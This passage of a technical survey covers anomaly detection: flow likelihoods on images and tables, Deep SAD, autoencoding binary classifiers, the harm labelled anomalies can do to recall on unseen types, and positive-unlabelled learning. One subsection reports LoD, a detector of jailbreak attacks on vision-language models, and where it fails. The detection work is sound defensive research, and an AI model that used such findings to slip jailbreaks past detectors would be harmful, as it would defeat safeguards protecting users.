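Kim and Yoon's own method, SPEM, adds random noise to each image before the flow scores it. It adds more noise to images that are less similar to the stored normal images, which raises their entropy and lowers their likelihood. SPEM's AUROC was at least 0.92 on all ten pairs tested, but similarity alone did as well or better on nine of them, and SPEM was only 0.0003 better on the tenth. SPEM also worked when the flow received only the noise, without the image. So most of the information in these tests came from the pre-trained network. The flow did help when Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with weaker artificial ones, which had an AUROC of 0.76 alone and 0.78 to 0.82 with SPEM.

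*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proposes checking whether a flow's output looks like the expected noise. For the stuck monitor, the 100 converted readings should follow a bell curve, but they are all zero. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier fixes for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers, and instead compares batches of inputs using values from inside the model.

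### Data with fewer features

Likelihood works much better on tables of measurements. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple flow on half of the normal data in each of the 47 tables in ADBench and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. The flow's mean AUROC was 0.858, the best of 14 detectors. The next best scored 0.836, Deep SVDD 0.769 and the one-class support vector machine 0.656.

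These figures probably overestimate performance on new data somewhat, because the researchers chose each detector's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the same 47 tables. This required labelled anomalies, though the researchers did it for all the detectors.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to the number of features and how closely they are related. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while a small photograph has 3,072, and neighbouring pixels are usually much alike. Kim and colleagues count a likelihood failure only when most other detectors do clearly better. On one table of yeast data, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but so was that of most other detectors.

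They also ran the flow on ADBench's representations of images and text instead of the raw data. Its AUROC was 0.953 on the animals and vehicles and 0.910 on factory defects, but only 0.584 on house numbers and 0.501 on film reviews. A flow can thus do well on images when another network has turned them into useful features, but it can't recover information that the features lack.

### A detector for jailbreaks with images

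Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, apply an autoencoder to a similarly short list of features. Vision-language models take images as well as text, and jailbreaks can use either. They train their detector, LoD, without any jailbreaks.

In LoD, Liang and colleagues first train a separate linear classifier on each layer's representations of 100 safe inputs and 100 openly harmful ones. Each classifier gives a probability that an input is unsafe. LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on held-out examples and lists their probabilities for each input, about one number per layer. They then train an autoencoder on the lists from 320 safe inputs and use its reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

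Liang and colleagues tested LoD on six types of jailbreak. The table compares it with the best of five earlier detectors for each model.

| Model | Mean AUROC, LoD | Lowest AUROC, LoD | Mean AUROC, best earlier detector | Mean recall of LoD at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.823 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 0.925 | 0.941 | 76% |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 72% |

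LoD had its lowest AUROC on the same type of jailbreak on all three models. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught none of these jailbreaks on any model, even though its AUROC on LLaVA was 0.965, because a few safe inputs scored higher than all of them. One harmless request, to write code that reproduces a figure, scored higher than a jailbreak that Liang and colleagues examined. LoD did much better with a threshold that flags about 10% of held-out safe inputs, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on this type.

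The autoencoder trains only on normal data, but the layer classifiers do not. As with MTK, the detector for text prompts, the jailbreaks are absent from training, but the kind of harm behind them is partly known. The classifiers also contribute more to detection than the autoencoder does. Mean AUROC fell to between 0.857 and 0.875 when Liang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a separate threshold for each layer, and it fell further when they kept the autoencoder but gave it the raw representations instead of the classifiers' outputs.

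The safe test inputs came from a different collection than the jailbreaks, so LoD could in principle be detecting which collection an input came from. Liang and colleagues checked this partly by scoring harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics, which were unlike the training data. These questions averaged 0.03 to 0.13, about the same as the other safe inputs. The jailbreaks averaged 0.22 to 0.90, depending on the type of jailbreak and the model.

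## Adding labelled anomalies to a detector built on normal data

One-class and generative detectors do not use labelled anomalies. Ignoring them lowers recall on the known type only slightly in the blood-pressure example, but much more when an anomaly changes only one feature among many. Several methods therefore keep a model of normal data and use labelled anomalies to adjust it.

For blood pressure, the adjustment can be as simple as moving two cut-offs. The one-class detector flags the highest and lowest 2.5% of normal readings. A hospital with records of patients with high blood pressure can detect more such patients, at the same 5% false positive rate, by lowering both cut-offs so that the detector flags more normal readings at the top and fewer at the bottom.

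| Normal flagged at the top | Normal flagged at the bottom | Readings accepted | Known caught | Unseen caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 100.4 to 139.6 | 85% | 85% |
| 4% | 1% | 96.7 to 137.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 89.1 to 136.5 | 91% | 46% |
| 5% | none | all below 136.4 | 91% | about 2 in a million |

A lower cut-off that flags only one normal patient in 1,000 still catches 46% of the low-pressure patients. The binary classifier has no lower cut-off, which raises its recall on the known type by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is a reason to keep a boundary that encloses the normal data, even when labels are available. But labels can lower recall on the unseen type even when the boundary does this, as the middle rows show.

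### Starting from the normal data

One way to combine labelled and unlabelled cases is to start from a classifier and add unlabelled data, usually assuming that nearby cases belong to the same class. The other is to start from a one-class detector and add labels. Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argued that only the second is suitable for anomaly detection, because new types of anomaly appear after training.

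Görnitz and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data. The training set had two clusters of normal cases and one small cluster of anomalies. When the test set had the same three clusters, classifiers trained with or without additional unlabelled data clearly beat an unsupervised detector. When the test set also had two new clusters of anomalies, the classifiers missed them and did worse than the unsupervised detector, which caught only about 40% of anomalies. Their method did best in this second test.

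That method adds labels to SVDD, the method that looks for the smallest ball around the normal data. It minimises

$$R^2-\kappa\gamma+\eta_u\sum_i\xi_i+\eta_l\sum_j\xi_j^*$$

under three kinds of constraint, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation of a case, $c$ the ball's centre and $R$ its radius:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{unlabelled:}\quad &\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2\le R^2+\xi_i\\ \text{labelled normal:}\quad &\lVert\phi(x_j)-c\rVert^2\le R^2-\gamma+\xi_j^*\\ \text{labelled anomaly:}\quad &\lVert\phi(x_j)-c\rVert^2\ge R^2+\gamma-\xi_j^*\end{aligned}$$

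The margin $\gamma$ is the gap that labelled cases should keep from the ball's surface. Each $\xi$ is at least zero and measures how badly a case breaks its constraint. The parameters $\kappa$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_l$ set the relative weights. A labelled anomaly can move the ball away from itself or shrink it, but the detector still flags everything outside the ball, including cases unlike any labelled anomaly.

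Standard methods can find the single best solution to SVDD, but once some points must lie outside the ball, a search can get stuck on a poor solution. Görnitz and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, there is an equivalent problem without this difficulty. They also developed a way to choose which cases an expert should label next, partly to find new clusters of anomalies quickly.

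### Deep SAD

Deep SAD, the method of *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, makes a similar change to Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place normal data near a fixed centre $c$. Suppose there are $n$ unlabelled cases $x_i$ and $m$ labelled cases $\tilde x_j$, with $\tilde y_j=+1$ for normal and $\tilde y_j=-1$ for anomalous. The network's weights $W$ then minimise

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^m\left(\lVert\phi(\tilde x_j;W)-c\rVert^2\right)^{\tilde y_j}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\lVert W^\ell\rVert_F^2.$$

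Because of the exponent, a labelled normal case adds its squared distance from the centre to the loss, so training pulls it in, while a labelled anomaly adds one divided by its squared distance, so training pushes it out. An anomaly with a squared distance of 0.1 adds 10, and one with a squared distance of 10 adds 0.1. Training therefore acts mostly on anomalies that look normal and very little on those already far away. With no labelled cases, the formula is the same as Deep SVDD's.

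Ruff and colleagues first tried subtracting each anomaly's squared distance to the centre from the loss. Training diverged, because the network could lower its loss without limit by moving anomalies farther out. The inverse of the squared distance, which they used instead, can't go below zero. It also doesn't specify where anomalies should go, so they needn't form a cluster. And it discourages collapse, since a network that mapped every case to the centre would have an enormous loss on the labelled anomalies.

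The anomaly score is still the distance from the centre. A new type of anomaly should therefore score high if the network maps it anywhere away from the normal data, but the loss does not guarantee that it will. The formula treats unlabelled cases as normal, which is a problem if some are anomalies.

The main experiments used three datasets of ten classes each, containing handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs of objects. One class was normal, a second supplied the labelled anomalies, and the other eight were absent from training. The table gives the mean AUROC over all 90 ways to choose the first two classes, with labelled anomalies making up 1% or 20% of the training set.

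| Images | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, 1% | Deep SAD, 20% | Classifier, 1% | Classifier, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.928 | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.928 | 0.956 |
| Clothing | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.744 | 0.814 |
| Objects | 0.609 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.556 | 0.805 |

These figures pool the known type with the eight unseen ones. On objects, a perfect score on the known type alone would have raised the average by only about 0.04, but the actual rise with 20% labels was 0.21. So labels for one type of object helped the detector find other types, at least on average. On clothing, the gain was under 0.02.

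Labelling more types of anomaly improved detection further. When a tenth of the unlabelled cases were anomalies, the AUROC on objects was 0.586 with no labelled types, 0.718 with one and 0.804 with five. Part of that rise came from having fewer unseen types in the test.

### The autoencoding binary classifier

Reconstruction detectors can use labels in much the same way. Yamanaka, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Autoencoding Binary Classifiers for Supervised Anomaly Detection*, built a classifier, the ABC, whose output depends only on how well an autoencoder rebuilds the input. If $L(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the probability that $x$ is normal is

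$$p(\text{normal}\mid x)=e^{-L(x)}.$$

A perfect reconstruction gives a probability of 1, an error of about 0.69 gives one half, and a large error gives a probability near 0. The loss is the usual one for a classifier with two classes. With $y=1$ for normal data and $y=0$ for known anomalies, it is

$$y\,L(x)-(1-y)\log\left(1-e^{-L(x)}\right).$$

For normal data, the loss is the reconstruction error $L$, so without known anomalies the method is an ordinary autoencoder. For a known anomaly, the loss falls as the error grows, at a rate of $1/(e^{L}-1)$, which is 9.5 at an error of 0.1, 0.58 at an error of 1, and 0.007 at an error of 5. For normal data, the loss always rises with the error at a rate of 1, so normal data soon influence training more than anomalies that the network already reconstructs badly. An earlier method instead subtracted the error on anomalies from the loss. Its training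 was unstable because the network could keep reducing the loss by reconstructing anomalies ever worse, and it lost its ability to reconstruct normal data.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, the ABC labels an input normal only if the autoencoder can rebuild it, so it should flag most unfamiliar inputs.

Yamanaka and colleagues scored known and unseen anomalies separately. Their artificial data had two interlocking half-circles, one normal and one a known anomaly, with a cluster of unseen anomalies on the far side of the normal one. In the digit data, odd numbers were normal, 0, 2, 6 and 8 were known anomalies, and 4 was the unseen anomaly. In the network traffic from the 1999 contest, one flooding attack was the known anomaly and the remote-access attacks were unseen. In the object images, cars were normal, trucks were known anomalies and dogs were unseen anomalies. All figures are AUROCs.

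| Data | Classifier, known | Classifier, unseen | Autoencoder, known | Autoencoder, unseen | ABC, known | ABC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-circles | 0.972 | 0.000 | 0.859 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Digits | 0.998 | 0.758 | 0.968 | 0.892 | 0.998 | 0.835 |
| Network traffic | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.998 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.884 |
| Objects | 0.780 | 0.613 | 0.534 | 0.465 | 0.847 | 0.793 |

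The classifier in the table is a neural network, and it fails on the half-circles just as the blood-pressure classifier did. The ABC beat this network on the unseen type in all four tests. On the digits, however, the plain autoencoder detected the unseen 4 better than the ABC did, so the labels seem to have made detection worse there. A support vector machine, also a classifier, scored 0.893 on the unseen network attacks, slightly better than the ABC. Each data set had only one unseen group, so these tests can't show how often labels help with new types.

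The ABC also keeps an autoencoder's blind spots wherever it has no labelled anomalies. In the earlier two-arm example, an autoencoder with a one-number code perfectly rebuilds any pressure that is equal in both arms. Suppose the only labelled anomalies are patients with high pressure in both arms. An ABC whose decoder never outputs more than 140 would have a low loss, because it would rebuild a normal patient well and a reading of 180 badly. But it would still rebuild 70 in both arms perfectly, and so classify that patient as normal.

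### When labels make a detector worse

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested directly whether labelled anomalies can reduce recall on other types. They compared two detectors at the same false positive rate, one trained on normal data alone and the other also on labelled anomalies. Their measure, the relative scoring bias, is the difference in recall:

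$$\xi(s,s')=\text{recall}(s')-\text{recall}(s),$$

where $s$ is the score without labels and $s'$ the score with them. A positive value means that the labels helped. In the blood-pressure example, moving from the equal split to the 4% and 1% split gives a relative scoring bias of about +4 percentage points on the known type and −10 on the unseen type.

Ye and colleagues compared six detectors. Two of them, Deep SVDD and an ordinary autoencoder, trained only on normal data. The other four also trained on labelled anomalies. Deep SAD and a related hypersphere classifier are the counterparts of Deep SVDD, and the ABC and another supervised autoencoder are the counterparts of the ordinary autoencoder. The data were pictures of clothing, satellite images of soil, and recordings of cellular radio spectrum. In each run, one class was normal and one anomaly class supplied the labelled examples, with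 one labelled anomaly for every ten normal cases. The researchers measured recall on each anomaly class separately, at a 5% false positive rate.

In the clothing data, tops were the normal class. The table shows the mean recall of Deep SVDD, which uses no labels, and of Deep SAD with labelled shirts, labelled sneakers, or an equal mix of both. The types are ordered from most to least like a shirt, based on the distance between pixel values.

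| Type | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

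Labelling shirts, which look a lot like tops, greatly improved recall on shirts, pullovers and coats but reduced it on a range of other types, including bags and sneakers. Boots, which the detector had mostly caught without any labels, became hard to detect. Labelling sneakers, which look very different from tops, raised recall on the other footwear and on bags and left it about the same on the remaining types.

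Labelling both groups gave the best results overall but still made the detector worse on trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers. The same happened when the mix was 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

The contrast was even sharper in the radio data. The anomalies were four kinds of spectrum misuse: two narrowband signals, which are hard to tell from normal use, and a wideband signal with and without an obstacle in its path.

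| Misuse | No labels | 10 ms narrowband labelled | Unobstructed wideband labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unobstructed | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A security team that added examples of the 10 ms signal to its training data would have fixed its detector's worst weakness but, without noticing, lost at least half of its recall on attacks the detector had caught almost every time. The other three detectors trained with labels had the same problem. Their recall on the two wideband types fell from around 90% or more to between 43% and 54%.

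Ye and colleagues think that labelled anomalies which resemble normal data force a large change in the scoring function, and that this change affects other types of anomaly unevenly. This fits the blood-pressure example, where patients with a mean reading of 150 overlap the normal group. The detector catches more of them by lowering the upper cut-off, but the lower cut-off must then also move down to keep the false positive rate fixed. If the known patients had a mean reading of 200, the original cut-offs would already catch all of them, so the labels would give no reason to move either cut-off. Adding synthetic anomalies, as Lau and colleagues do, is one way to limit how far the lower cut-off drops.

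This pattern has exceptions. When sneakers were labelled as anomalies, the hypersphere classifier's recall on trousers fell from 32% to 11%, although Deep SAD's barely changed. Pixel similarity is also only a rough guide to what a network treats as similar, and nobody can measure it for a type of anomaly that hasn't appeared yet.

The results also show that average recall can rise even when recall falls on most unseen types. With shirts as the labelled anomalies, Deep SAD's average recall over the eight unseen types of clothing rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, although it fell on five of them. The gains on unseen objects in Deep SAD's original tests are also averages, so they could hide large losses on particular types.

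### How much data it takes to measure the harm

Ye and colleagues also worked out how many validation cases are enough to estimate the relative scoring bias. If a share $\alpha$ of the cases are anomalies, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$n\ge\frac{8}{\epsilon^2}\left[\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}+C\right].$$

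Here $C$ depends on how steeply the detectors' scores change around their thresholds. The printed formula for $C$ probably contains an error, because its value changes if every score doubles, which can't affect recall. For small $\alpha$, the bound grows roughly with $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$, so halving either the share of anomalies or the tolerated error requires about four times as many cases.

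The bound is very cautious. With 10% anomalies, an error of at most 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, its first term alone requires about 1.3 million cases. In Ye and colleagues' simulations with artificial data, the estimates had largely settled by 10,000. A recall measured on 1,000 anomalies has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Each clothing type had several thousand test images, so random variation in the test set can't explain the fall from 92% to 29% on boots.

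The validation anomalies must also be a fair sample of those that will occur in deployment, which is harder to ensure. A team can use the formula to check whether its labels hurt recall on anomaly types it already has, but not on types it has never seen.

### The benchmark evidence for using labels

The results in ADBench, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, seem much more favourable. They used 57 data sets and varied the share of training anomalies that had labels. With only 1% labelled, most methods that combine labels with unlabelled data, a group that includes Deep SAD, beat the best unsupervised method. The group's median AUROC was 0.756, against 0.608 for ordinary classifiers. With 5% labelled, the figures were 0.810 and 0.727. Most classifiers needed about 10% labelled to beat the best unsupervised method.

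However, Han and colleagues' benchmark doesn't hold any type of anomaly out of training. They put 70% of each data set into training and 30% into the test, with the same share of anomalies in both, then labelled some of the training anomalies. The test anomalies therefore come from the same mixture as the training anomalies.

With 1% of the training anomalies labelled, some types must have had no labelled example. The dataset of object photographs has 263 anomalies from nine classes. About 184 of them are in the training set, so 1% is roughly two images. The other seven or more classes were still in the training data, without labels, and the benchmark reports one score for all types together. A detector could therefore improve on the labelled classes, get worse on others, as Ye and colleagues' did, and still score higher overall. ADBench is good evidence that a few labels help when future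 anomalies resemble past ones, but weak evidence about types that are absent from training.

Another of Han and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the question. They fitted a model to the normal cases in each data set and generated four kinds of artificial anomaly:

- local anomalies, which lie around the normal clusters but spread out more widely
- global anomalies, scattered evenly over a range slightly wider than the data
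- dependency anomalies, whose features are individually ordinary but unrelated to one another, like a patient whose two arms give very different readings
- clustered anomalies, which sit together in a group far from the normal data

Labels helped with clustered anomalies, because a few examples represent the whole group. For the other three kinds, most detectors with labels did worse than the best unsupervised detector. On local anomalies, nearly all of them did worse than the Local Outlier Factor, even with every training anomaly labelled. Han and colleagues suggest that a partial set of labels biases the detector when anomalies have little in common. But they chose the best unsupervised detector separately for each kind, which someone who doesn't know what anomalies to expect can't do.

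Labels were more useful against irrelevant features. When the researchers added half as many random features as there were original ones, the classifiers' performance fell by at most 5%, while detectors without labels, and those that combine labels with unlabelled data, lost up to 10%. A classifier can use labels to learn which features to ignore, information that the distance score lacked in the 100-feature example.

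### Later tests

Two later papers are relevant to the harm that Ye and colleagues found, though neither directly replicates their work. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes an experiment on coloured digits with a classifier whose only training anomalies were blue. The researchers trained a second network to alter an anomaly until the classifier accepted it as normal. A blue zero came to look roughly like a normal digit, but a cyan five and a yellow eight did not. They concluded that the classifier had learned to detect blue and couldn't generalise to other colours. They call this bias previously unreported, although Ye and colleagues had measured a closely related effect three years earlier. The experiment used an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show whether a detector with a closed boundary would have the same bias.

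Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) address the opposite imbalance in *AnoOnly*. They argue that in methods such as Deep SAD, the many similar normal cases outweigh the few labelled anomalies during training. The common remedy is to show the network the same anomalies repeatedly, but this makes it overfit to them and detect unseen types less well. Their method drops the term that pulls normal data towards a centre and keeps only the term that pushes labelled anomalies away. Normal data still shape the network through batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its average and spread over a small batch of cases. Since almost every case in a batch is normal, this keeps normal data centred without a separate pull.

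Zhou and colleagues report that the change improved several existing methods and that the resulting detectors generalised well to unseen types. However, their main comparisons follow ADBench's design, in which the training and test sets contain the same mixture of anomalies, so most of the reported improvement is on types present in training.

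## Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Deep SAD and the ABC treat every unlabelled case as normal. If some of those cases are anomalies, training on them makes the detector more likely to accept the same types of anomaly that the labelled examples train it to flag. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning corrects for the hidden anomalies without finding them. It needs a set of labelled anomalies and an estimate of how common such anomalies are in the unlabelled data.

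Suppose a hospital has blood pressure readings from undiagnosed patients, 10% of whom have high blood pressure, and separate readings from patients confirmed to have it. The undiagnosed patients average 123 and the confirmed ones 150. The 10% with high blood pressure contribute 0.1 × 150 = 15 to the average of 123, so the rest contribute 108. Dividing by 0.9 gives an average of 120 for the normal patients, even though the hospital doesn't know which patients are normal.

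### Subtracting the anomalies' share

The same subtraction works for any average, including a classifier's average loss. Write $p_N$ and $p_A$ for the densities of normal data and known anomalies, and let $a$ be the share of anomalies in the unlabelled data. The unlabelled data then have the density

$$p_U(x)=a\,p_A(x)+(1-a)\,p_N(x).$$

Let $\ell(x,1)$ be the loss on a case $x$ if it is an anomaly and $\ell(x,0)$ the loss if it is normal. With full labels, a classifier would minimise

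$$a\,\mathbb E_A[\ell(x,1)]+(1-a)\,\mathbb E_N[\ell(x,0)],$$

where $\mathbb E_A$ and $\mathbb E_N$ are averages over anomalies and normal data. Without labelled normal data, nobody can compute the second term directly. But the mixture formula gives

$$(1-a)\,\mathbb E_N[\ell(x,0)]=\mathbb E_U[\ell(x,0)]-a\,\mathbb E_A[\ell(x,0)].$$

One calculates the right-hand side by scoring all the unlabelled cases as if they were normal, then subtracting the amount that the hidden anomalies should have added, estimated from the labelled anomalies.

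Since the two sides are equal for every possible classifier, the same classifier minimises both. With enough data, the PU classifier therefore has the same boundary as one trained on fully labelled data and flags $x$ when $a\,p_A(x)>(1-a)\,p_N(x)$. In the hospital example, it flags readings above 142.3, which catches 78% of patients with high blood pressure but fewer than one in ten million of the unseen patients with low blood pressure. PU learning removes the need for labelled normal data, but it misses the same unseen anomalies as the binary classifier because it compares the same two groups.

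A cruder method is to train an ordinary classifier to separate known anomalies from unlabelled data. The ratio it learns is

$$\frac{p_U(x)}{p_A(x)}=a+(1-a)\frac{p_N(x)}{p_A(x)},$$

which rises and falls with the likelihood ratio. With unlimited data, this classifier would rank patients in the same order as the PU classifier and have the same AUROC, and only its threshold would be wrong. The correction matters more when data are limited, or when the score isn't a likelihood ratio, as in a one-class detector.

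PU learning can even beat full labelling when labelled normal data are scarce. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite an earlier result that, for fairly simple models, the guaranteed error is smaller for the PU classifier when

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{n_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}<\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{n_N}}.$$

Here $n_A$, $n_U$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of labelled anomalies, unlabelled cases and labelled normal cases. With 250 labelled anomalies, 4,750 unlabelled cases and $a=0.1$, the PU classifier has the better guarantee unless the alternative is trained on more than about 1,900 labelled normal cases.

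### When the estimate goes negative

A loss can't be negative, but the subtraction can produce a negative number. Suppose a large network memorises its labelled anomalies, so that classifying any of them as normal would give a loss of 20. It hasn't memorised the hidden anomalies, and its average loss on the unlabelled data, scored as normal, is 0.5. With $a=0.1$, the estimated loss on normal data is 0.5 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.5. Training minimises this estimate, so it would push the number lower still by making the network memorise the labelled anomalies more strongly.

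Kiryo and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They trained a PU network on 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits, and compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on only 100 even and 50 odd digits. The PU network had about 500 times as many parameters as the ordinary classifier had labelled images. Its training loss fell below zero. Its loss on new images fell at first, then rose above the ordinary classifier's.

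They replaced the estimate with

$$\max\{0,\ \mathbb E_U[\ell(x,0)]-a\,\mathbb E_A[\ell(x,0)]\}.$$

When the difference is negative for a small batch of training cases, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to raise it. This version had the lowest loss on new images at the end of training. Its estimate of the true loss is slightly too high, but the error shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

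In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) use the absolute value of the difference instead. If the difference falls below zero, the loss rises, so ordinary training corrects it without a special step. They found this method as accurate as the earlier one or slightly better.

Both versions need a value for $a$, which a team usually has to estimate. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with values between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true share. Underestimates did more harm than overestimates, and on photographs of animals and vehicles the best value was 1.2 times the true share. They suggest that a higher value keeps the method further from the uncorrected estimate, which overfits.

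### A hidden new type counts as normal

The mixture formula assumes that the hidden anomalies are of the same types as the labelled ones. The following derivation is not taken from any of the PU papers, but it needs only their formula. Suppose the unlabelled data also contain a share $b$ of a new type of anomaly, with density $p_B$, that nobody has labelled:

$$p_U(x)=a\,p_A(x)+b\,p_B(x)+(1-a-b)\,p_N(x).$$

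Subtracting the known anomalies' share now leaves

$$p_U(x)-a\,p_A(x)=b\,p_B(x)+(1-a-b)\,p_N(x).$$

The new type stays in the part that the method takes to be normal, and the loss includes a penalty, with weight $b$, for flagging it. The classifier therefore labels $x$ normal whenever

$$(1-a-b)\,p_N(x)+b\,p_B(x)>a\,p_A(x).$$

For low blood pressure this changes little, because the classifier would have missed those patients anyway. It changes a lot for a type the classifier would otherwise catch, such as patients in a hypertensive crisis, whose mean reading is 180. If the unlabelled data contain 10% high-pressure patients and no crisis patients, the classifier flags everything above 142.3 and catches more than 99.9% of crisis patients. If 5% of the unlabelled patients are in crisis, the best classifier flags only readings between about 142 and 167 and catches about 10% of crisis patients.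 At a reading of 180, the odds are 45 to 1 in favour of "normal".

More data of the same kind would only reinforce this. Raising $a$ to 0.15, the true share of all anomalies, increases recall on crisis patients only to about 15%, because it subtracts more of the known type and none of the new one. Strictly, crisis is no longer an unseen type, because the training data contain it. But no label marks it as an anomaly, so the classifier learns to accept it.

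In one experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd treated even digits as normal data and odd digits as anomalies. When the labelled anomalies covered all five odd digits, a PU classifier mislabelled 5.5% of test images. When they covered only 7 and 9, while the unlabelled data still contained 1, 3 and 5, the error rose to 35.1%. The digits 1, 3 and 5 made up 30% of the images, so a classifier that passed all of them as normal and kept its 5.5% error rate on the rest would have mislabelled about 34%.

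The error also rose from 14.1% to 28.8% on newsgroup posts, and from 12.3% to 27.4% on photographs where the anomalies were four kinds of vehicle and only airplanes had labels. The unlabelled vehicles again made up 30% of the photographs, so the classifier probably caught some of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test a case where the new types were missing from the unlabelled data, so these figures don't separate the harm of hiding a new type from the harm of not labelling it.

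### Labelling normal data instead

The problem disappears if the labelled data are normal cases. If $c$ is the share of normal cases in the unlabelled data, then $p_U(x)-c\,p_N(x)$ is the density contributed by all other cases, including new types. Training then pushes the classifier to flag crisis patients even if nobody has recognised them as a separate type.

Sansone, De Natale and Zhou (2016), in *Efficient Training for Positive Unlabeled Learning*, describe learning from positive and unlabelled data as a generalisation of one-class detection. The classifier can learn from the unlabelled data where anomalies lie, rather than assuming that they are spread evenly. But it learns about only the anomalies that occur there. If no undiagnosed patient in the unlabelled data has low blood pressure, the classifier accepts as normal a reading of 70, which a one-class detector would flag.

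Rare anomalies are also hard to learn this way. If 98% of the unlabelled cases are normal, the loss on anomalies is a small difference between two nearly equal averages, and random variation can exceed it. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (Le, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2023) compared such a PU classifier with a new method that also uses some labelled anomalies. On tabular handwriting data with 2% anomalies, the PU classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and the new method 0.98. On spam data with 40% anomalies, the PU classifier had 0.93 and the new method 0.94.

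Both methods assumed that 20% of cases were anomalies in every data set, which may explain some of the gap on rare anomalies. Le and colleagues also drew their test anomalies from the same mixture as the training ones, so the advantage of using labelled anomalies may not extend to new types.

*Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) presents a method for cases where the labelled anomalies cover only some types. In anomaly-detection terms, the method splits the loss into parts for normal data, labelled anomaly types, and everything else. It calculates the first two from labelled cases. For the third, it estimates how likely each unlabelled case is to belong to one of the labelled groups, and gives cases that resemble neither group more weight as anomalies, so a new type hidden in the unlabelled data counts as anomalous. Hsieh and colleagues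 report that this works better than PU learning without the anomaly labels.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy replaces labelled normal data with two unlabelled sets, an older one whose anomalies match the labelled ones and a newer one that may contain new types. It assumes that normal data are the same in both sets. A PU classifier trained on the older set estimates how likely each case in that set is to be normal. Weighted by these estimates, the older set can stand in for labelled normal data, and a second classifier learns to separate normal cases from the anomalies in the newer set.

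When only 7s and 9s were labelled in the digit data, this approach and a single-step version of it had error rates of 7.1% to 9.4%, against 35.1% for the ordinary PU classifier. When the labels covered every odd digit, both did worse than the ordinary classifier, with error rates of 10.0% to 11.6% against 5.5%.

A test on email, with labelled spam from 2005 and newer mail from 2007, shows the limits of the approach. The ordinary PU classifier had an error rate of about 41%, the new methods 25% to 33%, and a classifier trained on labelled mail from 2007 only 0.6%. The legitimate mail had also changed, from messages sent at Enron to messages from a university server, which broke the assumption that normal data stay constant. The approach also can't help on the first day of a new attack, because the second classifier can learn the attack only after it appears in the newer set.

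### The correction inside a one-class or generative detector

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, keep the PU correction but replace the classifier with a model of normal data. Their training loss is

$$a\,L_A^{+}+\left|L_U^{-}-a\,L_A^{-}\right|.$$

In PUAE, the autoencoder version, $L_U^-$ and $L_A^-$ are the average reconstruction errors on unlabelled data and labelled anomalies. The difference inside the absolute-value bars estimates the reconstruction error on normal data. $L_A^+$ is the ABC's loss on labelled anomalies, which is large when the network reconstructs them well. PUSVDD has the same structure, but replaces the reconstruction error with the squared distance from Deep SVDD's centre, and the ABC's loss with Deep SAD's inverse distance.

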